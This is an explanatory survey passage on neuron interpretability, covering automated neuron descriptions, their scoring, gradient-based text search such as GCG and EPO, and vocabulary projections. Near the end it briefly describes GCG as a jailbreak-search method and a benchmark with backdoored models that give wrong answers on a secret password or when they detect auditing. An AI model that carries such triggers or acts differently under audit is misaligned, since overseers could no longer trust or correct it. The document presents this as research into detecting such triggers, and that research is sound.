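### Are neurons the wrong unit?

Olah and colleagues took the neuron that responds to cats, foxes and cars as a sign that neurons are not necessarily the right units for understanding a network. But neurons are still more meaningful than random combinations of neurons. *Network Dissection* (2017) tested this by applying random rotations to a 256-channel layer of AlexNet, which replaced the channels with combinations of them without losing information. If all combinations were equally meaningful, about as many should have matched human-labelled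 concepts after a rotation as before. Instead, the number of matches fell as the rotation got larger.

A likely reason is that many networks set negative values to zero separately for each neuron, which gives the neurons' own directions a special role. In Olah and colleagues' experience, too, random directions often seemed interpretable, but less often than neurons.

Learned directions are a stronger alternative to single neurons than random directions are. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) reports that combinations of neurons were on average more interpretable than single neurons, both in convolutional networks and in recordings of neural responses to images.

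Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, tested this with 481 people, who gave 16,835 responses in three experiments. For each of 80 neurons in a network, they took the 300 images that excited it most and learned ten directions from the layer's activations for those images, using non-negative matrix factorisation. This method works like a sparse autoencoder but allows no negative values in the directions. They then chose the direction that was strongest in the most images.

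Participants saw nine photographs that strongly excited either a neuron or a direction, next to nine contrasting photographs. They then chose which of two new photographs shared the pattern of the first nine. People did consistently better with directions than with neurons, and the advantage grew in deeper layers. The procedure favours directions somewhat, because each one represents a common pattern among the neuron's top images, with the others filtered out. The result shows that the pattern is easier to recognise, but it doesn't show that the pattern accounts for everything the neuron does.

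The choice of unit also affected which network seemed easier to understand. Colin and colleagues found that learned directions were more spread out across neurons in ResNet50 than in the older VGG16. ResNet50 was the more interpretable network when they compared directions, but comparing neurons hid this difference. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) ranked six vision transformers using SAE features instead of neurons.

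## Describing a neuron in words

Whichever unit researchers study, someone has to look at the pictures or the top-activating photographs and say what they have in common. A description in words can cover every possible input, and anyone can test it on inputs that weren't used to write it. If a channel detects black dots on red, its activation should be high for a new photograph of a ladybug and low for one of a lemon. Programs can now write such descriptions for thousands of neurons, but it has been harder to establish whether the descriptions are right.

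### Matching a channel to labelled regions

*Network Dissection* chooses a channel's description from a list of 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, objects and scenes. It measures the overlap between the channel's activations and the labelled regions as follows:

1. Run every labelled image through the network and record the channel's activation at each position.
2. Find the threshold that only 0.5% of these activations exceed.
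3. Enlarge each grid of activations to the size of the labelled image and mark the pixels that reach the threshold as active.
4. For each concept, divide the number of pixels that are both active and labelled by the number that are active, labelled or both.

The last step gives the intersection over union (IoU), with pixel counts summed over the whole image collection. Suppose 100 pixels are active, 80 are labelled "dog" and 40 are in both groups. Then 100 + 80 − 40 = 140 pixels are in at least one group, and the IoU is 40/140, or about 0.29.

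*Network Dissection* counts a channel as a detector for a concept if the IoU is above 0.04, so this channel passes. Even 7 shared pixels would be enough, since 7/173 is just over 0.04. The threshold has to be low because so few pixels can be active. If a concept covers 10% of all pixels, a channel that is active on 0.5% of them can't score above 0.05, even if every active pixel shows the concept. If the active pixels were random, it would score less than 0.005 on average. A channel labelled "dog" therefore responds to dogs far more than chance, but it may miss most of them.

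Raters checked the labels of channels that people had already found interpretable. They looked at the 15 image patches that most activated each channel and judged whether the label described most of them. In the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes, they accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of labels written by people. In the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%, partly because the list had too few suitable colours and textures.

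The fixed list can also produce close but misleading labels. For one channel, the program selected "crosswalk" where a person had written "horizontal lines".

### Open-ended descriptions of image features

MILAN, introduced by Hernandez and colleagues in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022), generates a phrase instead of choosing from a list. It learned from over 50,000 human-written descriptions of what activates individual neurons. According to *DeViL* (2023), the people writing them saw the 15 images that activated each neuron most, with everything masked except the regions where the neuron was active.

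*MAMI* (2024) gives the formula that MILAN uses to choose a description *d* for a set of top-activating images *E*:

*d*\* = argmax [log *p*(*d*|*E*) − log *p*(*d*)]

The first term favours descriptions that are probable for these images, and the second penalises those that are probable whatever the images. For example, "an object" might have a probability of 0.3 for these images and 0.2 in general, which gives log(0.3/0.2) = 0.41. If "spotted wings" has probabilities of 0.05 and 0.0005, it gets log(0.05/0.0005) = 4.6. The more specific phrase scores higher, although "an object" is six times as probable for these images.

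Oikarinen and Weng's *CLIP-Dissect* (2022) labels neurons without labelled regions or human descriptions. It uses CLIP to score how well each image in a collection matches each word in a list, and records the neuron's average activation for each image. The neuron's label is the word whose scores across the images are most similar to the neuron's activations. The list is still fixed, but it can be very long, such as the 20,000 most common English words, because nobody has to label any images. However, if CLIP misjudges what an image shows, the neuron's label can be wrong too.

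### Predicting activations from a description

In 2023, OpenAI researchers applied a similar idea to a language model and added an automatic test. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, studied the neurons of GPT-2, whose inputs are tokens (words or pieces of words). Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, summarise the first step: a second language model receives texts with the neuron's activation for each token and writes a short description. A language model then uses the description to predict the neuron's activations, which is called simulation. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations:

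*r* = average of (*a* − mean of *a*)(*p* − mean of *p*) / (*s*ₐ*s*ₚ)

Here *a* is the actual activation, *p* the prediction, and *s*ₐ and *s*ₚ their standard deviations. A perfect description gives 1 and a useless one about 0. For example, suppose a neuron responds only to "can't":

| Word | Actual activation | Predicted from "negative contractions" | Predicted from "the word can't" |
|---|---|---|---|
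| can't | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| won't | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| don't | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| cat | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Correlation** | | **0.33** | **1** |

OpenAI announced this work in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, which came with descriptions and scores that GPT-4 wrote for every neuron in GPT-2. In the copy of the announcement that AI Singapore reposted in 2024, OpenAI acknowledged that the vast majority of the descriptions scored poorly and that GPT-4's descriptions were worse than people's. A low score doesn't necessarily mean that the description is wrong. The simulating model may have used a good description badly, or the neuron may have no short description.

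The score also depends on which texts the test uses. Suppose the test words are "can't", "can't", "cat" and "go". Both descriptions in the table then predict (8, 8, 0, 0) and both get a perfect correlation. The broad description is still wrong, but the test doesn't include "won't" or "don't", which would reveal the error. This can easily happen when half of the test texts are top-activating examples and the rest are a small random sample, as in the scoring that Bills and colleagues used.

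### Descriptions that are too broad or too narrow

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) compares 18 ways of scoring a description. It illustrates the problem using six images (two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo) and a neuron that responds to pets. The neuron is active for the dogs and the cat.

| Description | Share of active images that fit it (recall) | Share of fitting images that are active (precision) | IoU |
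|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

For a neuron that detects pets, the description "pet" has the same recall as "animal", which is too broad, and the same precision as "dog" or "cat", which are too narrow. Only the IoU is higher for "pet" than for all three. When people look at a neuron's top images and judge whether a description fits, they are measuring recall, so the raters who checked *Network Dissection*'s labels could have accepted labels that were too broad.

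Oikarinen and colleagues also deliberately spoiled correct descriptions, using real neurons in vision and language models. They removed half of a description's labels at random to make it too narrow, and added about as many wrong labels as there were right ones to make it too broad. A reliable score should fall in both cases. Only five of the 18 scores did so consistently, including IoU and correlation.

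Correlation passed the test only when the inputs were a fair sample. On such a sample, making the description too broad lowered the correlation for 99.9% of neurons. When the inputs were 25 top-activating ones and 25 random ones, it fell for only 60%.

### What the strongest activations leave out

Even a well-chosen score gives little information about inputs that its threshold excludes. Oikarinen and Weng's *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) describes neuron 136, which activates most strongly for snow and less strongly for dogs. The older methods they compared found only the snow.

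Suppose 20 photographs of snow give such a neuron activations between 8 and 10, and 600 photographs of dogs give it activations between 3 and 4. The description "snow" fits all of the top 20 photographs but leaves out the 600 dog photographs that also excite the neuron. If the next layer uses the neuron's activation unchanged, the dogs could easily affect the network's behaviour more than the snow does.

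Oikarinen and Weng divided the activations between zero and the maximum into eight equal ranges and counted which classes appeared in each. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) proposes a similar fix for *Network Dissection*, giving each range of activations a separate label. A unit may look uninterpretable at the usual threshold but be interpretable at lower activations, or the reverse.

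Middling activations can also expose a bias. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024) reports a test in which a model had to classify shapes in artificial images but had also learned to rely on where the shapes appeared. This bias was apparent from the images with mid-range activations, but not from those with the highest. Presumably, an image with the right position and the wrong shape activates the neuron somewhat, but too weakly to rank among the top images.

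### Generating images from the description

An open-ended description such as "spotted wings" may not match any label in an image collection. *CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) therefore gives the description to an image generator and compares the neuron's activations for the generated images with its activations for a varied set of real control images.

Their main score, called AUC, is the proportion of pairs in which the generated image excites the neuron more than the control image does. If two generated images give activations of 5 and 3, and three control images give 1, 4 and 2, the generated image has the higher activation in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 0.83. A description unrelated to the neuron should score about 0.5.

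Kopf and colleagues first tested this on output neurons, whose correct description is the class name. Across four networks, the correct names scored 0.98–0.99 on average and random names 0.44–0.49. They then tested neurons near the end of six networks, for which the correct descriptions are unknown. CLIP-Dissect's descriptions averaged between 0.78 and 0.95, depending on the network, and MILAN's between 0.44 and 0.65.

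Some of MILAN's low scores may come from the test itself. MILAN's descriptions included "white areas", "similar patterns" and "nothing", which an image generator can hardly draw. Scores were also lower in early layers, whose features are harder to put into words. But a description that neither a person nor a generator can turn into an image is not much use as an explanation either.

CoSy is good at detecting descriptions that are too broad, but not those that are too narrow. The generated images show only what the description mentions, so they can't show what else the neuron responds to. For the pet neuron, some images generated from "animal" would show bears and flamingos, which would lower the score. Images generated from "dog" would all activate the neuron, so "dog" would score as well as "pet". Oikarinen and colleagues found this bias in both of CoSy's scores.

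### Several descriptions for one neuron

For a polysemantic neuron, any single description is likely to be too narrow or too vague. Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues' *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) therefore gives each neuron in a language model five descriptions. PRISM works as follows:

1. Collect 1,000 text excerpts from the top 1% of the neuron's activations, spread evenly over that range.
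2. Convert each excerpt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
3. Sort these lists into five clusters.
4. Give a language model the 20 most strongly activating excerpts from each cluster and ask what they share.

OpenAI's earlier work marked one GPT-2 XL neuron as possibly having a single meaning. PRISM's descriptions of it include numbers and time periods, personal experiences or opinions, and the words "a" and "an" before certain nouns.

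The researchers adapted CoSy to text to test the PRISM descriptions. For GPT-2 XL, they compared these descriptions with OpenAI's single descriptions and with PRISM descriptions reassigned to the wrong neurons.

| Descriptions for GPT-2 XL | AUC |
|---|---|
| PRISM, best of five | 0.85 |
| PRISM, average of five | 0.65 |
| OpenAI, single description | 0.64 |
| Reassigned descriptions, best of five | 0.65 |
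| Reassigned descriptions, average of five | 0.52 |

The best of five wrong descriptions scored about as well as OpenAI's single description, so having five attempts raises the score a great deal. It is fairer to compare PRISM's best of five, which scored 0.85, with the best of five wrong descriptions, which scored 0.65. That gap still shows that PRISM finds something real, although its average description is no better than OpenAI's.

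The results for sparse autoencoders were much weaker. For features in the language model Gemma, the best of five averaged 0.54, slightly below the 0.58 for a method that also uses a feature's effect on the model's output.

PRISM always produces five descriptions, even for a neuron with one meaning, so it also measures how similar the five are. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) lets the number vary. A language model writes broad descriptions of the neuron's top examples, and another step splits these into single conditions, such as "activates at the start of a comment in code". A clustering program groups similar conditions, and the language model then revises one description from each group. The revision runs for up to five rounds, with eight candidates per round, and keeps the candidates that best predict the neuron's activations.

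Liu and colleagues found an average of 2.2 to 5.5 meanings per neuron in three language models, depending on the model and layer. Revising NeuronScope's descriptions raised the correlation between predicted and actual activations by about 0.05 to 0.10, to between 0.39 and 0.66. This gain was measured against the unrevised descriptions, not against another method. Choosing the best of up to 40 candidate descriptions can also raise the score by luck, unless the final test uses texts that played no part in the choice.

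The number of meanings is also uncertain, because the program groups descriptions, not the texts that excite the neuron. The three descriptions of one neuron in Llama 3.1 were the word "Rolla" (a town in Missouri), towns known for particular institutions or events, and towns anywhere in the world. The last covers the other two, so the three look more like attempts to describe one meaning than like separate meanings.

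### Testing descriptions in a loop

OpenAI found in 2023 that GPT-4's descriptions of neurons scored better when it generated possible counterexamples, saw how the neuron responded to them, and revised the description. More recent systems make this the main procedure. *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-5 to propose four descriptions of a sparse-autoencoder feature from the ten text excerpts that activate it most strongly. GPT-5 then writes new text to test each description, checks how strongly the feature responds, and accepts, rejects or revises the description.

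Neuronpedia, a website that publishes automatic descriptions, described one feature in the language model Qwen3-4b as negative contractions with "n't". SAGE tested "won't" and "don't", found that neither activated the feature, and narrowed the description to the ending of "can't". The top examples alone had not ruled out the broader description.

Han and colleagues compared SAGE's descriptions with Neuronpedia's, using GPT-5 to write both. In one layer of GPT-OSS-20b, text written from a SAGE description activated the right feature 67% of the time, compared with 12% for Neuronpedia. When they used the descriptions to predict activations on other text, the gap was smaller, 0.68 against 0.52, and in one layer of Qwen3-4b there was no gap. SAGE selects descriptions by writing text that activates the feature, so a large advantage in the first test is unsurprising. They tested only ten features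 per layer.

For images, *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) combines a language model with an image generator. The language model proposes a phrase, the generator draws five images of it, and the phrase's score is the neuron's average activation on those images. The process runs for ten rounds, with the language model using the scores so far to propose each new phrase. One neuron's starting labels included "pool table" and "dumbbell", and the search arrived at "weightlifting". This is activation maximisation over phrases, similar to DEXTER's search for words but without gradients.

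In a quarter of cases, the winning phrase was not in the starting list of ImageNet class names. LINE's average CoSy score was 0.95, compared with 0.84 for CLIP-Dissect. But LINE and CoSy used the same image generator. When Zaigrajew and colleagues switched LINE to a different one, its scores fell but stayed above those of the other methods.

They also measured how well the descriptions predicted activations across whole sets of real photographs, using a separate network to judge how well each photograph fit the description. LINE again did best overall, but its average correlation was only about 0.05, against 0.02 for CLIP-Dissect. The judging network may be part of the reason the correlations are so low. Still, a phrase that almost always produces images that excite a neuron can tell us very little about the neuron's activation for an ordinary photograph. LINE also tends to follow one meaning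 of a polysemantic neuron and miss the others, because only the highest average activation counts.

Other agents choose their own experiments. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) describes an agent, built on Claude Opus 4.1, that studies components of a language model. In each round it reads the latest results, writes three to five hypotheses and decides what to test next. The system in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) tests its hypotheses on real activations and can rank them by seven measures.

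Two descriptions that sound alike can lead to different predictions. For one Gemma feature, Neuronpedia lists both "scaling up and down" and one that emphasises particular words, such as "downsize" and "upscale". Testing the feature on a sentence about a firm that halves its staff, without any of those words, would help to decide between them.

*SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) reverses the task by giving an agent a description and asking it to find the matching feature in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary. The agent can submit up to 64 texts of its own at a time and see which features they activate most. The evaluators then test the feature it finally chooses on separate texts, and change that feature's activation to see how the model's output responds.

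## Language models: computed text and readings of the weights

An agent that tests descriptions has to think of texts to try. Activation maximisation can instead compute a text from the language model's gradients, without starting from a description. The image methods do not work directly on text, because it has nothing like a colour value that can change slightly.

### Why a gradient step doesn't reach another word

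As Keller and Eisenmann explain in *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a language model turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a list of numbers, called its embedding. It computes everything else from these lists. A token can't be changed gradually the way a pixel's colour can, because the vocabulary contains nothing between "dog" and "cat".

Suppose a model has three words, with embeddings of two numbers each, and one of its neurons has the activation 4*x*₁*x*₂.

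| Word | Embedding | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| dog | (1, 0) | 0 |
| cat | (0.8, 0.6) | 1.92 |
| car | (0, 1) | 0 |

The gradient at "dog" is (0, 4), so a step of size 0.01 leads to (1, 0.04). No word has that embedding, and the nearest word is still "dog".

One workaround is to search among embeddings and round to the nearest word only at the end. If the search ends at (3, 2.8), the activation is 33.6, but the nearest word, "cat", gives only 1.92. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, point out that rounding can lose activation in real models too.

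Another workaround lets each position in the text hold a blend of all the words, and the search adjusts the proportions. But an equal blend of "dog" and "car" has the embedding (0.5, 0.5) and an activation of 1, although neither word excites the neuron on its own. Gumbel-Softmax reduces this problem by adding random noise to the proportions and sharpening them, so that each blend is close to a single word. According to Thompson and colleagues, this technique had moderate success on small models but failed on the language model BERT.

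*Automated Feature Labeling with Token-Space Gradient Descent* (Schulz and Fallows, 2025) uses a search of this kind to find a label for a feature rather than a text that excites it. The search favours labels that predict the feature's activations and sound natural, and it penalises blends spread over many tokens. It found suitable labels for features that detect animals, mammals, Chinese text and numbers. So far it handles only fairly simple features and single-token labels.

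### Swapping one token at a time

Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which researchers developed in 2023 to find prompts that get past a model's safety training, uses real tokens throughout. The gradient only helps to choose which swaps to try. Replacing one token with another changes the activation by roughly

*g* · (new embedding − old embedding)

where *g* is the gradient at the old embedding. At "dog", this gives 2.4 for a swap to "cat" and 4 for a swap to "car". The estimate ranks "car" first, although its true activation is 0. A gradient is accurate only for small changes, and a swap is a large one. GCG therefore draws candidates at random from the tokens with the best estimates, runs each altered prompt through the model and keeps the one that does best.

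Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, measured how much the estimate helps. They sampled replacements from the 1,024 tokens with the best estimates. Tokens near the top of this list were barely more likely to raise the activation than those near the bottom, but when they did raise it, the increase tended to be larger. The estimate also undervalued some good replacements, mostly punctuation and formatting tokens.

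### Trading activation against fluency

GCG usually produces gibberish that mixes languages, punctuation and pieces of words. This resembles the noise that an unconstrained image search produces, and the remedy is similar. Thompson and colleagues subtract a penalty for improbable text:

*L*(*t*) = *a*(*t*) − *λ* × average of −log *p*(token | the tokens before it)

Here *t* is the text and *p* is the probability that a language model assigns to each token. The average is the text's cross-entropy, which is low when the text is predictable. Cross-entropy averaged 3.7, with a standard deviation of 1.1, for 12-token excerpts from the Pile, a large text collection. Thompson and colleagues therefore regard text below 6 as reasonably ordinary.

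The target can be an output as well as a neuron. One test was a search for texts that do not contain "dog" but after which the model Pythia-12B would predict "dog". The activation in the formula was the score of "dog" minus the score of the next most likely token. The last three columns of the table apply the formula to three of the results.

| Text | Score difference | Cross-entropy | *λ* = 10 | *λ* = 1 | *λ* = 0.1 |
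|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "animaux can range from those that can quickly rile your" | 1.13 | 4.5 | **−44.3** | −3.4 | 0.7 |
| "canine not running is shown by 1. >The" | 3.24 | 5.3 | −50.1 | **−2.1** | 2.7 |
| "canine reading Bh triv …" | 4.62 | 9.8 | −93.8 | −5.2 | **3.6** |

Each text wins for one value of *λ*. The best value differs from feature to feature, so Thompson and colleagues search with several at once. They call their method Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO):

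1. Start with eight prompts of 12 random tokens and choose eight values of *λ* between 0.1 and 10.
2. For each position in each prompt, use the gradient to select 512 promising replacements.
3. Make 32 variants of each prompt, changing one token in each.
4. From all the variants, keep the best one for each value of *λ*.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for 300 rounds. Every 30 rounds, discard all the prompts but one and continue from there, which helps the search to leave local maxima.

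A run takes about 200 seconds on one graphics processor and produces texts ranging from fluent ones to ones that strongly excite the neuron. The total time grows with the number of neurons, whereas a single pass through a dataset can cover thousands of them. Computing text is therefore faster only for someone studying a few neurons.

### The "example" neuron

Thompson and colleagues ran EPO 60 times on one neuron in layer 10 of Pythia-12B. The strongest prompts contained phrases such as "for example", "i.e." and "so if", or the Spanish "ejemplo". The neuron also responded to the misspelling "exmaple" and to combinations like "ie for example", which suggests that it adds up evidence from several phrases. Such combinations rarely occur in real text. Computed prompts with a cross-entropy of about 4, close to the average for the Pile, produced activations higher by 1 to 1.5 than the best examples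 from 500 million tokens of that dataset.

A single run could easily have missed this, because the highest activation ranged from 2.4 in the worst run to 10.2 in the best. The description also applies only to activations above about 5, because many unrelated prompts activate the neuron more weakly. Even the strongest prompts for a neuron in layer 3 had no obvious common theme. They included list numbers such as "1:", words such as "modules", and the word "depending".

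EPO's advantage over searching a dataset depends a good deal on allowing unusual text. Thompson and colleagues also maximised 50 random directions in each of seven Pythia layers. EPO reached higher values than a search through 100 million tokens of the Pile, but the Pile did slightly better when they counted only computed texts with a cross-entropy below 6.

### Does the text need to be fluent?

Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025), in *ContextBench*, argue that fluent texts are more likely to occur in real use and reveal more about what triggers a behaviour. Their benchmark has 715 tasks, and in 205 of them the goal is to excite a sparse-autoencoder feature. They also extended EPO in two ways. EPO-Assist has GPT-4o rewrite the current prompts every 50 rounds and adds the rewritten versions to the search. EPO-Inpainting keeps the tokens that excite the feature most, along with a random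 selection of others, and has a second language model fill in the rest.

EPO-Inpainting beat plain EPO on 60% of the features and lost on 37%. Plain EPO beat the top dataset examples on 95% of the features and GPT-4o on 97%, though GPT-4o had seen those examples and an automatic description from Neuronpedia. One such description was misleading because the feature responded mostly to the number "1". GPT-4o followed it and failed, while the EPO methods found texts that strongly activated the feature.

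These comparisons count only texts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9. People's ratings of fluency agreed closely with cross-entropy on a sample of texts, but the upper limit is high, since a typical token at 9 has a probability of about 1 in 8,000. Thompson and colleagues' limit of 6 corresponds to about 1 in 400, though they measured it with a different model.

Cardoso and colleagues question whether fluency matters for this purpose. They compared methods on 486 features of Gemma 2 2B, scoring texts only by activation, and GCG beat EPO on 63% of the features. In *ContextBench*, EPO had beaten GCG on 92%, largely because most of GCG's texts were too improbable to qualify. Cardoso and colleagues also gave GCG six independent searches, whereas EPO's prompts tend to become variations of one another.

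Their own method, ADAPT, beat GCG on 70% of the features and EPO on 79%. It builds its starting prompts from tokens that are likely under the language model, then alternates between token swaps guided by gradients and swaps guided by the model's predictions. It also keeps three groups of prompts separate so that one early success doesn't displace all the others. The starting prompt matters because GCG often gets stuck. Even from the same starting prompt, the final activations of different GCG runs typically varied by 20% of the highest activation in the dataset.

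In a further test, three people rated how clearly computed texts showed the pattern that a feature detects. Adding a fluency penalty to GCG did not noticeably change the ratings, and stronger penalties lowered the activations. Texts that produced higher activations tended to be rated clearer, with a correlation of 0.65 for plain GCG. When gibberish activated a feature more strongly than any dataset example, it usually contained a recognisable pattern.

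However, the raters saw an explanation of the feature and its top examples next to each text, so they only had to recognise a known pattern, which is easier than discovering an unknown one. Fluency may still help someone who has only the computed text, and it matters when the aim is to find inputs that could occur in practice.

Even fairly natural text can reach its target in an unintended way. In one *ContextBench* task, the goal is to edit a story so that the model is more likely to predict that economists find a healthcare plan "rash" than "sound". EPO inserted "shingles", "fever" and "headache", which led the model to predict "rash" in the sense of the skin condition.

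For other tasks, Graham and colleagues trained models to give wrong answers whenever a secret password appears. EPO found a one-token password in 5% of attempts and never found a longer one. Part of a password has no effect on the answers, so swapping a single token doesn't bring the search closer. Thompson and colleagues describe a similar problem with ordinary words made of two tokens, because changing only one token makes the text less fluent and may not raise the activation.

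In another model, the trigger was any sign that someone was auditing it, and EPO failed when it targeted the model's wrong answers directly. Graham and colleagues then used examples of the trigger to find a direction in the model's activations that detects the trigger. Maximising this direction produced texts that caused wrong answers nearly every time. The search can evidently work well with a good internal target, but finding this one required knowing the trigger.

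### Reading which words a neuron promotes

Neurons in a language model can also be interpreted from the weights alone, without any input or search. The model keeps a vector *x*, a list of numbers, for each token in the text, and every layer adds to it. A neuron in a feed-forward layer, which processes each token separately, uses its input weights to compute an activation *a*, then adds *a* times its output weights *v* to *x*. After the last layer, the model multiplies *x* by a vocabulary matrix *E*, which has one row per token, to get a score for each possible next token.

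*E*(*x* + *av*) = *Ex* + *a* × *Ev*

The last term is the neuron's direct contribution. Only the activation *a* in this term depends on the text, since *Ev* is computed from the weights alone. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) sort the vocabulary by *Ev* and read the words at the top.

Take the three embeddings from before as the rows of *E*, since some models use the same numbers for both purposes. A neuron with the output weights (2, −1) then has these effects:

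| Word | Row of *E* | Score in *Ev* | Probability before | Probability when *a* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | (1, 0) | 2 | 33.3% | 70.5% |
| cat | (0.8, 0.6) | 1.6 − 0.6 = 1 | 33.3% | 25.9% |
| car | (0, 1) | −1 | 33.3% | 3.5% |

The neuron promotes "dog" most. "Cat" also has a positive score, but its probability falls because the score of "dog" rises more.

Geva and colleagues tested whether such lists mean anything in real models by asking graduate students to look for patterns in the top 30 words of randomly chosen neurons. In GPT-2, 37% of the words belonged to a recognisable pattern, compared with 16% for random vectors. In a second model, trained on Wikipedia, the figures were 55% and 23%. One GPT-2 neuron promoted "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda", and another promoted units and quantities such as "kg", "percent" and "pounds".

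They also tested whether the lists predict what neurons do. They chose ten neurons in GPT-2 whose top words were related to safety or politeness and held their activations at a high value. On prompts that tend to provoke offensive text, the share of toxic continuations fell from 58.5% to 30.8%. The model also became slightly worse at predicting ordinary text.

### Later layers and other neurons

The equation covers only the neuron's direct path to the output. A neuron in an early layer also changes the input to every later layer. If a later layer swaps the two numbers in the neuron's contribution, turning (2, −1) into (−1, 2), the scores become −1 for "dog", 0.4 for "cat" and 2 for "car". The neuron then promotes "car", although reading its weights directly gives "dog".

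Researchers can partly correct for this. Barez and colleagues describe the tuned lens, which learns a separate transformation for each layer and applies it before the vocabulary matrix. Geva and colleagues found patterns in the word lists of early layers too, but a readable list doesn't show that the words reach the output.

Two neurons can also have an effect together that neither has alone. If one neuron contributes (2, −1) and another (−1, 2), the sum is (1, 1), which gives scores of 1 for "dog", 1.4 for "cat" and 1 for "car". Together the neurons promote "cat" most, although it is at the top of neither neuron's list.

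Geva and colleagues accept that combinations of neurons may have their own meanings, but there are far too many to check. They also found that the summed output of a whole layer was harder to interpret than single neurons. Because that sum mixes thousands of neurons, this result is weak evidence about small groups.

A word list can be misleading even in the last layers. Some neurons there promote rare, unlikely words. Geva and colleagues suggest that these neurons leave the model's top prediction unchanged, which isn't clear from the words.

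### What excites a neuron and what it causes

Output weights also give no information about when a neuron is active. The neuron that promotes "dog" might respond to words about vets, to the phrase "walk the", or to something unrelated to dogs. Top-activating examples and computed texts give some of this information, but they don't show what the neuron does to the output.

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that requires both views. One feature is active in sentences about business competition and promotes words about war. Together, these observations suggest that the feature helps produce phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

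They compared descriptions written from top examples with two kinds of output-centric description. VocabProj uses the words at the top and bottom of *Ev*. TokenChange sets the feature to a high activation in 32 random texts and records which tokens' scores change most, so it includes the effects of later layers. For both, a language model turns the list of tokens into a description.

Each description then had to pass two tests:

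- **Input test:** a language model writes five sentences that should excite the feature and five that should not. The first five must give a higher average activation.
- **Output test:** the experimenters raise the feature's activation while the model continues prompts such as "I think". A judge model has to pick the resulting texts from three sets, using only the description. Guessing would succeed a third of the time.

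Descriptions from top examples did better on the input test and output-centric ones did better on the output test, with gaps of up to 15–30%. This is partly unsurprising, since TokenChange and the output test both raise the feature's activation and measure what changes. The better evidence is that combining the sources helped with both tests. For features of Gemma 2, combined descriptions improved on the best single method by 6–10%. The input test is lenient, because one strongly activating sentence out of five can be enough to pass.

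VocabProj did worse on the output test in early layers than in later ones, as expected given the effect of subsequent layers. Both methods can describe only what tokens can express, so they are likely to fail on a feature that tracks a token's position in the text.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared the two views by hand for 100 features whose descriptions had passed both tests.

| How the descriptions relate | Share of features |
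|---|---|
| They are similar | 41% |
| They cover different aspects that fit together | 23% |
| The output description is a more general version | 23% |
| They have no clear connection | 13% |

The output-centric methods also take little computation. For all the feed-forward features of the smallest Gemma 2 model, VocabProj needed about 140 times less computation than collecting top examples from a modest sample of text, and TokenChange needed about 390 times less.

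They can also suggest inputs for "dead" features, which nothing in the dataset activates. These make up as much as 29% of the features in some of Gemma 2's sparse autoencoders. Gur-Arieh and colleagues built prompts for 1,850 dead features from the words and descriptions that the two methods had produced. The prompts activated 62% of the dead features in the autoencoders trained on the model's running vectors, but only 9% in those trained on feed-forward layers.

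In most successful cases, the prompt was only the beginning-of-text marker followed by one of the listed tokens. Random tokens might also have activated some of the features, because each feature was tested with up to 1,600 prompts and any activation counted as a success. The result shows that many "dead" features can become active, but not that they detect the words they promote.

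## Displaying the features of thousands of neurons

A computed image or a description explains only one unit. GoogLeNet has a few thousand channels in its nine main layers, and looking at 5,000 pictures for ten seconds each would take about 14 hours. A grid of pictures also doesn't show how the features of one layer feed into the next, or which channels detect the same thing. Checking every pair of 5,000 channels for matches would take about 12.5 million comparisons.

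### Overview first, details on request

Designers of interactive displays often follow a rule from the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman: show an overview first, let people zoom and filter, and give details when they ask for them. La Rosa and colleagues found that this is also a common design for displays of learned features. Applied to a network, it works roughly like this:

1. Compute a picture of the feature for every neuron, or collect its top-activating examples.
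2. Group similar neurons, or select the ones that matter for a particular class.
3. Draw the groups on one screen, each with a few small pictures.
4. Let the analyst zoom in, or hide everything unrelated to a chosen class.
5. When the analyst clicks on a group, show its neurons and the images that excite them.

Most of the difficulty is in the second step, because neurons can be alike in several ways. They may respond to the same classes, the same photographs, or the same places within those photographs.

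CNNVis, presented in *Towards Better Analysis of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2016), groups neurons by class. *Summit* (Hohman, Park and colleagues, 2019) selects the channels most active for one class and links them in a graph. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (Carter, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) groups patterns of activation across a whole layer. *NeuroCartography* (Park, Das and colleagues, 2021) groups channels that respond to the same places in the same photographs.

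| System | Network | Images | Pictures in the display |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNNVis | A classifier with 10 convolutional layers | 60,000 small photographs in 10 classes (CIFAR-10) | Real image patches |
| Summit | GoogLeNet | 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes (ImageNet) | Computed images, with real patches on request |
| Activation atlas | GoogLeNet | 1 million ImageNet photographs | Computed images |
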